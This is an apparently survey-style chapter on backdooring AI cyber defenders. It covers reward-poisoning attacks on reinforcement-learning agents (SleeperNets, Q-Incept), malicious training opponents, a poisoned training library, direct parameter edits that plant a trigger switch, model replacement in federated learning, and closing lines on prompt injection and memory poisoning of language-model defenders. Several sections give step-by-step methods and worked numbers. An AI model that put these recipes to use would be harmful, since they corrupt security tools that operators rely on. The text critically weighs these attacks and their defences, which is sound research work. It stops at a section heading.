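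### Why a fixed bonus can be too small

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) uses a small decision problem to compare attacks, and the problem shows the weakness of fixed bonuses. An agent can take a⁺, which ends the episode with no reward, or a, which gives no immediate reward but a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

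Suppose the attacker adds the trigger and gives a reward of +c for the target action a⁺ and −c for the alternative a. The target action is worth c and the alternative 9 − c, so the attack works only if c is above 4.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the alternative is worth 99 − c, and c has to exceed 49.5. An attacker who fixes c in advance may set it too low for the states where the target action forfeits the most future reward.

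Setting the bonus very high causes a different problem. A bonus of 40 on 0.5 per cent of steps is worth 0.2 per step on average, so the agent may learn to prolong the episode to collect more bonuses. The 2024 paper gives an example of an agent switching from a fast route to a slow one for this reason. In Highway Merge, the weaker TrojDRL attack had a success rate of only 57 per cent with a bonus of 40 at that poisoning rate, and the agent's ordinary performance fell by about 10 per cent.

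### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

In SleeperNets, the attacker works out a separate reward for each poisoned step:

reported reward = (1 if the agent took a⁺, otherwise 0) − γ × V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the state that followed. The learner adds γ × V(s′) to the reported reward to account for the future, and this cancels the same amount that the attacker subtracted. The target action therefore totals exactly 1 and every other action totals 0, whatever would have happened next. In the example, the future after a is worth 9, so the attacker reports −9 for a.

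This would distort the agent's value estimate for the previous step, because reaching the triggered state now appears to be worth 1 instead of 9. The attacker corrects this by adding 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 to that step's reward. The agent's value estimates for clean states then stay accurate, and its normal behaviour does not suffer.

To calculate V(s′), the attacker needs to know what happened later. TrojDRL's attacker alters each step as it occurs. The SleeperNets attacker waits for the episode to finish, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each chosen step, and changes the stored record before the learner trains on it. Rathbun and colleagues proved that a learner that finds the best policy for the altered records will take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and behave optimally otherwise. In all six of their test environments, which covered driving, robot navigation,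 trading and games, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time and the agents kept at least 96.5 per cent of the benign return.

The attacker has to report rewards such as −9 and 7.2 in an environment where every true reward is 0 or 1. A check for impossible rewards would catch this immediately, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, unrestricted TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6.

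With rewards capped, the attacker can at most report 1 for a⁺ and 0 for a. The target action a⁺ is then worth 1, while a is still worth 9. Forcing the agent to take a⁺ more often during training does not help, because the episode actually ends each time and the agent becomes more certain that a⁺ is a poor choice.

### Q-Incept: rewriting what the defender did

Q-Incept works within the reward cap by changing the recorded action and leaving the outcome unchanged. The attacker finds a step where the agent took a and earned high rewards afterwards, adds the trigger to the stored observation, replaces a with a⁺ in the record, and sets the reward to 1. In the altered record, the agent appears to have seen the trigger, taken a⁺, and received 1 at that step and every later one. The target action is therefore worth 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 9 for the alternative, and no reward exceeds the cap.

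The same method works in the isolate-or-wait example from the previous section, where rewards lie between −1 and 0, isolating is worth −1 and waiting is worth −9. The attacker takes records in which the defender isolated the host, adds the trigger, relabels the action as "wait" and changes the reward from −1 to 0. Waiting then appears to be worth 0 when the trigger is present, so the defender learns that hosts become safe if it leaves them alone in that situation.

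The full attack on a PPO defender runs alongside its training:

1. The defender plays an episode and stores the observations, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker notes the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, which serve as limits on any false reward.
3. A second learner, a DQN that the attacker trains on the defender's clean experience, estimates how good each action was relative to what the policy would achieve on average.
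4. The attacker picks steps to poison, favouring those where the action was unusually good or unusually bad.
5. The attacker adds the trigger to these steps and relabels the good actions as the target action.
6. Every step now labelled with the target action gets the highest reward, and the others get the lowest. The attacker adjusts the reward of the step before to compensate, as in SleeperNets, but keeps it within the limits.
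7. The defender trains on the altered records.

The bad actions are useful to the attacker because they teach the defender that ignoring the trigger ends badly. Suppose a CAGE defender restores an enterprise server, for a reward of −1, and the server is clean at the next step. If the target action is Sleep, which does nothing, the attacker changes Restore to Sleep and the reward to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker then lowers the previous reward by 0.99. The altered record shows a clean server after the defender did nothing.

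### The two theorems

The proofs assume an idealised version of the attack, in which taking a⁺ in a triggered state actually has the same consequences as taking the best available action. By Theorem 1, a⁺ then has the highest Q-value in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows. By Theorem 2, a policy is optimal for clean states in the poisoned problem if and only if it is optimal in the original problem. A learner that finds the optimal policy for the poisoned problem will therefore achieve both of the attacker's aims.

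To see why the first theorem holds, let L and U be the lowest and highest true rewards, and let r̂ be the reward at the previous step. The attacker raises the reward for a⁺ by (r̂ − L)/γ and lowers the reward for any other action by (U − r̂)/γ. Since a⁺ already has the consequences of the best action, its value exceeds that of every alternative by at least (U − L)/γ.

The guarantee assumes that the trigger never occurs in a clean observation, that every clean state has exactly one triggered version, and that the set of actions is finite. It also assumes that the attacker knows the true Q-values and that the learner finds the optimal policy. In practice, the attacker estimates the Q-values with a DQN, and neural networks rarely find an exact optimum, so the theorems give a reason to expect the attack to work but do not guarantee it.

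The proof also drops the cap on rewards to simplify the algebra. With the cap, the target action can tie with the best one if the current and previous rewards are both at the maximum, which is normal in a CAGE network when nothing is wrong. The attack that Rathbun and colleagues ran uses the harsher rule in step 6, which breaks this tie by giving other actions the lowest reward.

### Results in CAGE Challenge 2

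Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO defenders for 5 million steps in CAGE Challenge 2. The target action was to do nothing. All three attacks had to keep their false rewards within the range of true rewards seen so far. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and success rates are followed by their standard deviations in brackets.

| Poisoning rate | Q-Incept: success, % | Q-Incept: benign return | TrojDRL: success, % | TrojDRL: benign return | SleeperNets: success, % | SleeperNets: benign return |
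|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.61 (15.01) | −44.19 | 0.00 (0.00) | −39.28 | 0.00 (0.00) | −57.82 |
| 1% | 93.21 (15.13) | −45.49 | 5.64 (7.73) | −53.11 | 0.06 (0.12) | −50.18 |
| 1.5% | 100 (0.00) | −50.98 | 2.24 (3.74) | −52.77 | 0.54 (0.89) | −41.44 |
| 2% | 98.62 (2.14) | −49.41 | 5.11 (4.99) | −64.41 | 1.86 (3.21) | −50.67 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for Q-Incept at 0.5 per cent, with a success rate of 30.06 and a return of −48.64.

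Q-Incept worked far better than the other attacks, averaging 93.21 per cent, but its results varied between runs. Four runs at 100 per cent and one at about 66 would produce a mean and standard deviation of that size. This variation matters to an intruder who needs the defender to stay idle for some time. If a defender responds to the trigger on 66 per cent of steps, independently each time, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of doing nothing for ten steps in a row.

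The benign returns would not have revealed the attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, neither TrojDRL nor SleeperNets planted a backdoor, but their defenders' average returns still differed by 18.5 points. All four Q-Incept returns fall between those two averages, so an operator could easily attribute the differences to chance. The TrojDRL and SleeperNets defenders are an imperfect comparison because they had also trained on poisoned data. In a smaller test on DQN agents playing Q\*bert, unpoisoned agents averaged 13,724 points, while agents poisoned at 0.5 per cent averaged 14,092 and obeyed the trigger 92.6 per cent of the time.

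Rathbun and colleagues tested which part of Q-Incept mattered by removing the relabelling of actions and keeping everything else, including the careful choice of steps and the false rewards. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent in CAGE, the attack's success rate never rose above 5 per cent.

The trigger is one of two features of the experiment that make it hard to judge the danger to a real network. Rathbun and colleagues added an extra true-or-false input to the defender's observation, which was true only in poisoned states. This ensured that the trigger could never occur by accident, as the theorems require, and that the comparison would depend only on the poisoning method. But no deployed defender would have an input that serves only to carry the attacker's signal. A trigger made of real alerts would probably be harder for the defender to learn, because the defender would have to distinguish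 it from similar patterns that call for a normal response.

The other is how success was measured. In the SleeperNets experiments, Rathbun and colleagues generated a normal episode, added the trigger to every observation in it, and calculated how often the agent would choose the target action. If the CAGE tests followed the same procedure, they covered only situations that a working defender gets into. A defender that has slept for ten steps faces a network with far more compromised machines, which it may seldom have seen in the later stages of training. The tests would not have measured whether it would keep sleeping then, or how much damage the intruder could do in the meantime.

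### Why CAGE was harder to poison than most games

All three attacks succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time in Breakout at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, and Q-Incept reached 98.3 per cent in Q\*bert at 0.03 per cent. The gap between these poisoning rates and the 1 per cent used in CAGE is somewhat smaller when counted in steps, because the game agents trained for longer. In Q\*bert, 0.03 per cent of 15 million steps is 4,500 poisoned steps, while in CAGE, 1 per cent of 5 million is 50,000, about 11 times as many.

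Rathbun and colleagues think Breakout is easy to backdoor because a player can often stand still for several steps without consequences, so training the agent to stand still on a trigger conflicts little with playing well. They are less sure why CAGE is harder, but they suspect the reasons are its large number of actions and the fact that doing nothing is never the best choice.

The defender's large number of possible actions would hinder SleeperNets, because its attacker cannot choose what the defender does. A CAGE defender that picks at random among 145 actions chooses the target action, sleep, about once in 145 steps, so 50,000 poisoned steps would contain only about 345 examples of it. The defender sleeps less often as it improves. Under Q-Incept, the attacker relabelled about half of the poisoned actions early in training and about 87 per cent by the end, providing tens of thousands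 of examples.

This does not explain why TrojDRL also failed, since its attacker can force the target action as often as they like. However, a forced Sleep actually gives the intruder a step, and the defender learns from the losses that follow. Under Q-Incept, the results of Restore are recorded as the results of Sleep. The failure of the version without relabelling also suggests that the consequences of a forced Sleep matter more than the choice of steps or rewards.

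The trigger in CAGE is a single bit, but its small size may not explain the result there. Although Kiourti and colleagues found that smaller triggers need more poisoning, Rathbun and colleagues used the same kind of trigger for a simulated robot car, and Q-Incept succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 0.05 per cent.

Highway Merge was even harder to attack, with Q-Incept succeeding only 61.6 per cent of the time even at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. True rewards there are always positive, which prevents the attacker from imposing penalties, and agents learn the task so quickly that the attacker's DQN has little time to learn. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained DQN, the success rate rose to 93.38 per cent. Because the CAGE simulator is public, an attacker could practise on a copy and do better than the main results suggest.

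### What the attacker needs access to

Rathbun and colleagues describe their attacker as more realistic than earlier ones because it stays within the limits on rewards and cannot change the simulator's code. But the attacker must still be able to read every episode and rewrite its observations, actions and rewards before the defender trains on them. PPO discards each batch after use, so the attacker has to keep this access for most of the training run. With DQN, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned records after the learner had drawn them from the replay buffer, because records poisoned early in training may become less effective as the policy changes.

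The 2024 paper assumes that the attacker has already broken into the machine on which the defender trains. Such an attacker could probably replace the finished policy file instead, with much less work. One advantage of poisoning is that the policy comes from the operator's own training run, so comparing the deployed file with the original would reveal nothing. Poisoning also suits a company that trains defenders for others and so has the necessary access from the start, which is the situation Kiourti and colleagues had in mind for their strong attacker. *Fox in the Henhouse* calls the access that most of this research assumes unrealistic and plants a backdoor without it.

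The attack also leaves a trace on the training machine, because training the second learner slows the run. Rathbun and colleagues, using a desktop computer, ran Q\*bert at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. At those speeds, 15 million steps would take 5.7 hours instead of 4.0, although they expect training the two learners in parallel to reduce the delay.

Range checks on rewards do not catch Q-Incept, and Rathbun and colleagues also tested it against defences that clean the trigger out of observations. The relabelled actions are easier to detect, at least in a network simulator. If the simulator's log of executed commands is kept on a machine the attacker does not control, an operator can compare it with the training records. Every relabelled step will show Sleep in one and a different command in the other.

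Once the backdoor is planted, the intruder still has to produce the trigger on the live network months later, in the form that the policy learned. If the operator has since replaced a sensor or changed how alerts are converted into inputs, the trigger may no longer reach the policy.

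## Attacks through training opponents, software components and shared model updates

To plant a backdoor with Q-Incept, an attacker has to rewrite training records for most of a training run. It may be easier to supply something that the operator installs willingly. Operators can download simulated intruders for their defenders to practise against, libraries that run the training, and finished policies. Some organisations also train one detector together by exchanging model updates, so each of them influences what the others use. These routes involve different kinds of poisoning:

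| What the attacker supplies | What it corrupts | Kind of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| A training opponent | The experience from which the defender learns | Data poisoning |
| A training library | The software that stores or processes that experience | Model poisoning |
| A finished policy | The parameters | Model poisoning |
| Mislabelled examples, in joint training | One member's training data | Data poisoning |
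| An altered update, in joint training | The shared parameters | Model poisoning |

The library is a borderline case, because it is software but may do its damage by altering stored data.

### Opponents that trigger a backdoor

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor that an opponent triggers by behaving in a particular way. TrojDRL's attacker had to paste a patch of pixels into the agent's input, which another player in the game cannot do. In the BACKDOORL scenario, a user downloads a policy from a malicious developer or pays the developer to train one. The user cannot find a backdoor among a neural network's parameters the way they can spot a suspicious branch in a program's code.

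The developer first trains a policy to lose as fast as possible by reversing the game's rewards and adding a penalty for every step. Next, they write a program that plays to win until its opponent shows the trigger, then switches to the losing policy. Finally, they train an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs, to imitate recordings of this program. Because of this memory, the opponent has to show the trigger only briefly. The losing policy has to be quick because the memory fades. In a race between simulated humanoids, it lost after 54 steps on average, while an agent that did nothing took 110 steps to lose.

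The developer controls the whole training process and supplies the finished parameters, so this is model poisoning even though an opponent triggers it later.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four physical contests: two races, a blocking game and sumo wrestling. The trigger was standing still. It cut the victim's win rate by between 17 and 37 percentage points, with the largest fall, from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent, in the humanoid race. Wang and colleagues say that the trigger made the victim lose more often, which is true of the other three contests. In the humanoid race, however, the victim's loss rate fell from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, because 69.3 per cent of games ended in a tie. That result would be less useful to an intruder, who would want the defender to lose rather than draw.

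Retraining the victims on 1,000 normal games weakened the backdoor in three contests, where their win rate against the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 points. Longer retraining brought almost no further improvement, probably because normal games seldom contain the trigger and so do little to change how the network responds to it.

### Opponents that teach the backdoor

The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supplies a practice opponent but has no other control over the victim's training. The opponent takes legal actions, sees only what any opponent would see, and never tampers with the victim's observations, rewards or parameters. Everything the victim records is true, so the opponent poisons the training data only through its behaviour.

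The attacker prepares three components in advance. One is a competent player, the winner of a tournament among ten policies. Another is a player that loses as quickly as it can, for example by moving its head into the opponent's fist in a boxing game. The third is a detector that works out the victim's last action from changes on the screen, which it did correctly more than 99.5 per cent of the time. During the victim's training, the opponent then runs through the following cycle:

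1. It plays normally, with a small chance at each step of starting the trigger.
2. It performs the trigger, usually four steps of doing nothing.
3. It watches the victim's next few actions.
4. If they match the sequence that the attacker wants, it plays to lose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes straight back to normal play.

The victim learns that a certain sequence of actions right after the trigger leads to easy points. Any learner that considers future rewards can learn this, which is why the attack worked on both PPO and DQN.

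All the experiments used games or simple simulated tasks, and none involved a computer network. The main experiments used the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround. In Surround, players leave walls behind them and try not to crash. The next table gives results for PPO when the opponent had a 3 per cent chance of starting the trigger at each step of normal play. The CNN, an image-processing neural network, received only the last ten frames, while the LSTM could also retain information from earlier ones.

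| Game | Network | Trigger works, % | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger in 10% of steps | Return, trigger in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4 | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0 | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3 | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

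The paper's abstract reports a peak success rate above 90 per cent and an 80 per cent fall in returns. The peak comes from one row of the results, for Boxing with an LSTM. In that setting, the return fell by 84 per cent when the trigger took up 30 per cent of the opponent's steps, but by only 18 per cent when it took up 10 per cent. With a CNN, the trigger worked about a third of the time in two of the three games.

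The abstract's figure for corrupted data, 3 per cent, is the chance of starting a trigger, and each trigger lasts four steps. In each cycle, the opponent plays normally for about 33 steps, performs the trigger for four and watches for up to four more. It therefore departs from normal play on about a tenth of steps, or more if it then plays to lose. This makes the 3 per cent figure hard to compare with the poisoning rates of TrojDRL or Q-Incept.

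The attack is also less stealthy than the paper suggests. In Pong with a CNN, the victim's return without the trigger fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at the 3 per cent setting and to 12.2 at 5 per cent. In a task where two agents push each other, it fell from −24.4 to −42.7 at 3 per cent. The paper's training curves for Pong with an LSTM look much the same with and without the attack at 3 per cent, but its appendix shows that even at 1 per cent the average Surround game lasted 1,837 steps instead of 1,241. An operator could notice such differences by comparing against an unpoisoned run, but someone who has only ever trained against the malicious opponent would not have one.

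Further training against normal opponents helped only a little. In Surround, 128,000 more steps reduced the trigger's success rate from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

### From a boxing game to a network

A malicious training intruder could try the same thing on a CAGE defender. It performs a trigger, such as scanning three machines in a set order. If the defender then sleeps for four steps, the intruder withdraws and does nothing for, say, 40 steps. Suppose the intruder holds an enterprise server during the four idle steps and the defender loses 4 points. One of the strongest CAGE entries lost about 14 points in 100 steps, or 0.14 per step. At that rate, the 40 quiet steps would save the defender about 5.6 points, so sleeping after the trigger would leave it about 1.6 points better off.

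The same arithmetic limits the attack, because a good defender loses so little in normal play that the intruder can offer it little by staying quiet. If the idle steps led to one Impact, which carries a 10-point penalty, the intruder would have to stay quiet for more than 70 steps to offset it, and a CAGE episode may last only 100 steps.

The intruder would also have trouble seeing what the defender did, unlike a Pong player, who can watch the other paddle. It can tell when it loses access to a machine, but not whether the defender slept or spent the step analysing another host. It would probably have to reward any action that left its own machines alone, which might suit it just as well.

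Doing nothing would be a poor trigger on a network because intruders often do nothing, and one of CAGE's three scripted attackers never does anything else. The intruder would need a more distinctive pattern, and in Pong such patterns were harder to teach. Three-step triggers that repeated one action worked between 39.7 and 65.1 per cent of the time, while the two mixed sequences that *Fox in the Henhouse* lists each worked 14.5 per cent of the time.

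A malicious opponent would stand out less in a cyber gym than in a game. The paper concedes that its opponent has to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, which a plain neural network cannot easily do. The extra code may look suspicious to someone who expects a neural network. In CAGE, the standard intruders are ordinary scripts, so such code would not look out of place, though a careful reviewer could still find the part that makes the intruder give up on purpose.

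### A poisoned training library

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks through the surrounding software rather than the opponent. The first, TrojanentRL, replaces the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that holds recent experience until the learner uses it. The replacement buffer alters observations and rewards so that the agent learns to associate a white pixel in the corner of the screen with the attacker's chosen action. The result resembles the weaker version of TrojDRL.

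The attacker has to get the altered buffer into a library that the operator installs, but does not have to break into the operator's machines. Vyas and colleagues cite a real case, torchtriton, a malicious package that exploited the way an installer chooses between packages with the same name. They describe their attack as needing much less access than earlier ones. This is a fair description of how the attacker gets in, but once installed, the malicious code can rewrite the experience in the buffer much as TrojDRL's attacker does.

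An operator who suspects a backdoor might retrain the policy from scratch, perhaps with a different network. This does not stop TrojanentRL, because the altered buffer poisons the new policy too. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands every defence based on retraining, but this holds only if the operator retrains with the same software. Retraining with a clean copy of the library would remove the problem, so the operator has to check the code as well as the policy.

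### Editing a finished policy

The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the parameters of a policy that someone else has already trained. It needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor, but the attacker needs a copy of the policy and a way to get the edited version to the operator, for example by uploading it to a public repository under a similar name.

The edit turns one neuron in each layer of the network into part of a hidden switch. The attacker disconnects the first neuron from every input except those that make up the trigger, then adjusts it to activate only when all of those inputs have the right values. Suppose the trigger is three bits of a CAGE observation, all set to 1. The attacker gives each bit a weight of 10 and sets the neuron's bias, a constant added to the total, to −29. When the trigger is present, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 − 29 = 1, and the neuron is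 active. If one bit is 0, the total is −9, and the neuron outputs zero because this type of neuron does so for any negative total.

Neurons in the later layers amplify the signal. If each of two layers multiplies it by 10, it is 100 times larger when it reaches the output, where it raises the score of the attacker's chosen action and lowers the scores of the rest. Without the trigger, the switch stays at zero, and the policy behaves as it would with those few neurons removed.

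Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games over 150 episodes. For each attack, the table gives three percentages in this order: the agent's score without the trigger, as a share of an unpoisoned agent's score; the fall in score when the trigger appears; and how often the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action.

| Game | TrojanentRL: normal score | TrojanentRL: fall | TrojanentRL: chosen action | InfrectroRL: normal score | InfrectroRL: fall | InfrectroRL: chosen action |
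|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Breakout | 97.8 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Q\*bert | 89.5 | 70.9 | 31.3 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Space Invaders | 98.0 | 77.9 | 23.5 | 100.0 | 73.4 | 100.0 |
| Seaquest | 75.8 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 87.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Beam Rider | 91.3 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 75.6 | 100.0 |

InfrectroRL gave the attacker almost complete control of the agent in every game, while TrojanentRL did so in only three. In the others, TrojanentRL's trigger made the agent play badly but didn't make it take the action the attacker had chosen. That might be enough for an intruder who just wants a cyber defender to perform badly, but not for one who wants it to take a specific action, such as sleep.

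The evidence that TrojanentRL matches or beats the earlier attack TrojDRL is less convincing, partly because TrojDRL performed poorly in these tests. TrojDRL produced the chosen action only 26.9 per cent of the time in Breakout, whereas Rathbun and colleagues achieved at least 99 per cent with it in the same game.

Vyas and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much normal performance the edit can cost. One of its two terms is:

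2 × r_max × γδ / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor and δ measures how much the edit changes the course of events. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no two policies can differ by more than 100 in total discounted reward. Even with δ at 0.01, this term alone comes to 198, so the limit guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer. The game scores are better evidence that the edit can go unnoticed, but in Q\*bert and Seaquest they fell by 13 to 15 per cent, which a careful buyer might notice.

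Retraining with a clean library would remove InfrectroRL, because the backdoor exists only in the edited parameters, but people who download a finished policy usually want to avoid training one. Two published defences that repaired agents poisoned by TrojDRL failed against InfrectroRL, and in Pong the defended agents lost by about 20 points out of a possible 21.

### Scaling an update to replace a shared model

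Companies that each see a few attacks could build a better detector together than any could alone, but they may not want to hand over their traffic records. *Federated learning* lets them train a shared model while keeping their data on their own machines. A central server sends the current model to each company, which trains it on its own data and sends back the changes. The server then averages these changes into a new shared model.

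According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), both insiders and outsiders can poison the data in a federated learning system, but only insiders can poison the model itself. An outsider could send misleading traffic to one company, as in the attacks on spam filters and worm signatures, and wait for that company to train on it. An insider is a dishonest member or someone who has taken over a member's training machine.

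The insider's problem is that averaging dilutes each contribution. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, solved it with an attack called model replacement. The server calculates the new model from the current one, G, and the members' trained versions, L₁, L₂ and so on:

new model = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + …]

If the attacker wants the new model to be X, it submits G + (n/η) × (X − G), where n is the total number of members and η is the server's learning rate.

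Suppose a model is shared by 100 equally weighted members, the server learning rate is 1, and one parameter is currently 2.0. In the attacker's backdoored model, that parameter is 2.3. If the attacker submits 2.3, the server divides the difference of 0.3 by 100, and the parameter moves to 2.003. The attacker therefore multiplies the difference by 100 and submits 32.0. The server divides the difference of 30 by 100, and the parameter becomes 2.3.

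This assumes that the other members' changes cancel out, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect once the model has nearly finished learning. If 99 honest members each raised the parameter by 0.05, it would end up at 2.35 instead. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that the changes did not cancel out in its experiments, and tuned the multiplier between 1 and the number of members. An attacker who does not know n or η can find a workable multiplier by raising it each round and testing the result.

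Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on image recognition with 100 members, ten of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. A single malicious update made the backdoor work almost 100 per cent of the time without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. Training on mislabelled pictures without scaling did not plant the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker with 1 per cent of the members did as well as a data poisoner with 20 per cent.

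In a second test, about 80,000 Reddit users jointly trained a model to predict the next word. Eight malicious members who scaled their updates were enough for the backdoor to work half of the time. Data poisoning would need far more malicious members, either 400 (according to the paper's introduction) or about 2,000 (2.5 per cent of members, according to its results section).

Backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared because honest members were still making large changes to the model, while those planted near the end tended to last. When members keep updating a shared detector, the attacker has many chances to act at a good moment.

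Other researchers found scaling less useful. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying malicious updates by 5 and by 10 raised the attack's success only slightly and reduced the model's accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic than sending mildly poisoned updates over many rounds, which takes longer but avoids a single very large change.

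### Clipping and robust averages

*Norm clipping* easily limits an update 100 times larger than usual, even if the server cannot identify the sender. The server or the members' software shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit in the example is 1, the attacker's change of 30 shrinks to 1 and moves the parameter by 0.01 instead of 0.3. The attacker would then need at least 30 rounds to move it by 0.3, and honest members might pull the parameter back during that time.

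*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who knows the limit and looks for a backdoor that needs only a very small change to the model, so that the update stays within the limit even after scaling. If the limit is 1 and the attacker multiplies the update by 100, the change before scaling can be at most 0.01. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that clipping, combined with a little random noise, can still reduce such attacks with little loss of performance.

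Bagdasaryan and colleagues were more pessimistic. In their word-prediction tests, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also made the model much worse at its normal task. With weaker clipping and noise, the backdoor worked for some trigger sentences if the attacker controlled 5 per cent of the members in a round.

The server can also use robust aggregation, replacing the average with a robust statistic, as ANTIDOTE did for network traffic. With the median, the attacker's submission of 32.0 would leave the parameter near 2.0. But taking the median also discards unusual knowledge from honest members. Suppose 20 hospitals train a detector together, and one has encountered a new kind of malware. Its update raises some parameter by 2, while the other 19 leave it unchanged. The average rises by 0.1, but the median does not move, so the shared detector may never learn to recognise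 the malware, even though sharing such knowledge is the reason for training together. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this kind of loss with no attacker present, when switching from averaging to the median reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent.

A robust aggregation rule can even help the attacker. Krum selects the one submitted model closest to its neighbours. Honest members' models are scattered because their data differ, so an attacker who submits several backdoored models very close to the current one has a good chance of having one selected. The server then adopts that model whole, so the attacker does not need to scale up its changes.

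Under *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that protects members' privacy, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. Without a new protocol, it cannot identify an unusual update or take the median of the updates.

### Experiments on shared intrusion detectors

Poisoning has so far done less damage in studies of federated intrusion detection than in studies of images and text, partly because the attacks tested were milder. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector across three members on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. When they flipped 60 per cent of one member's labels, that member's accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, but the shared detector's accuracy remained stable without any defence.

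This is data poisoning, although Muallem and colleagues call it model poisoning. It also provides little evidence about averaging, because their system pools the members' decision trees instead of averaging parameters, so a scaled update has no average to dominate. The two honest members supplied most of the trees, so a poisoned minority could not easily outvote them. However, each member had seen different types of attack. If only the poisoned member had examples of some rare type, the others could not correct its mistakes, and those mistakes would barely affect overall accuracy.

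*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, also cites experiments in which averaging made flipped labels largely ineffective. *PenTiDef* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated detectors in industrial networks, describes model poisoning as generally more effective than data poisoning. Stability after label flipping is therefore weak evidence that a detector would withstand a scaled update.

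*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tests a federated detector for internet-connected devices against both kinds of poisoning. In one test with 20 members, the attacker tries to make the detector confuse one class of traffic with another. The paper measures accuracy separately for the targeted class and the unaffected ones. It varies the malicious share from 10 to 50 per cent, and its main comparison of the defended and undefended systems uses 50 per cent. Ten malicious members out of 20 is a very demanding test, and probably few operators will face those conditions.

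### How many members are malicious?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argues that researchers had misunderstood the danger to systems in actual use. It sets out which attackers are realistic, introduces stronger attacks, and questions how well any of them work once the server has simple defences. *BadSampler* (2024) accepts much of this criticism. It says earlier papers made unrealistic assumptions about how many members there are, what share of them is compromised and what the attacker knows, and it designs its own attack to stay within practical limits.

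The share of malicious members matters because a large system uses only a few members in each round. If 10 of 10,000 members are malicious and the server picks 100 for each round, at least one malicious member will take part in about one round in ten. Clipping limits that member to a small change to the shared model, and honest members then have several rounds to undo it.

*XFED* (2026) shows how quickly the damage grows with the share of malicious members. It simulates 10,000 members, with 1 per cent chosen per round, on a dataset of shopping records. When a robust aggregation rule called SignGuard is the defence, the paper's measure of damage rises from 22.47 with 5 per cent of members malicious (500) to 73.22 with 20 per cent (2,000), which leaves the shared model nearly useless. Compromising either number of members would take a considerable criminal operation.

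The dispute is mostly about attacks that lower overall accuracy, the kind Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrate on. It does not settle how many members an attacker needs for a backdoor, which does not affect overall accuracy.

The threat also differs between a group of companies and millions of phones. In a group of 20, one malicious member is 5 per cent of the membership, and the server will probably collect updates from every member in every round. A company that has signed a contract has more to lose by cheating than the owner of an anonymous phone, but an intruder who has taken over the company's training server does not care about its reputation.

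## Poisoned memory and learned rules in defenders built on language models

An attacker who poisons a shared detector has to change its parameters, either directly or through one member's data. If the defender is built on a large language model, the attacker can instead corrupt its notes on past incidents, because the model's answers also depend on the text it receives with each request.

When a new alert arrives, the software around the model typically converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The software then gives the model the few stored notes whose embeddings are most similar. Some defenders also turn their cases into general rules, which they store and retrieve in the same way.

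In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The effect ends with the model's answer, so the attacker has to get the text in front of the model every time. In *memory poisoning*, the defender saves the hostile text, or a conclusion drawn from it, and applies it to later cases. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that one successful write is then enough. Prompt injection on its own is a form of evasion, but it can also be used to poison the memory.

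### Instructions hidden in logs

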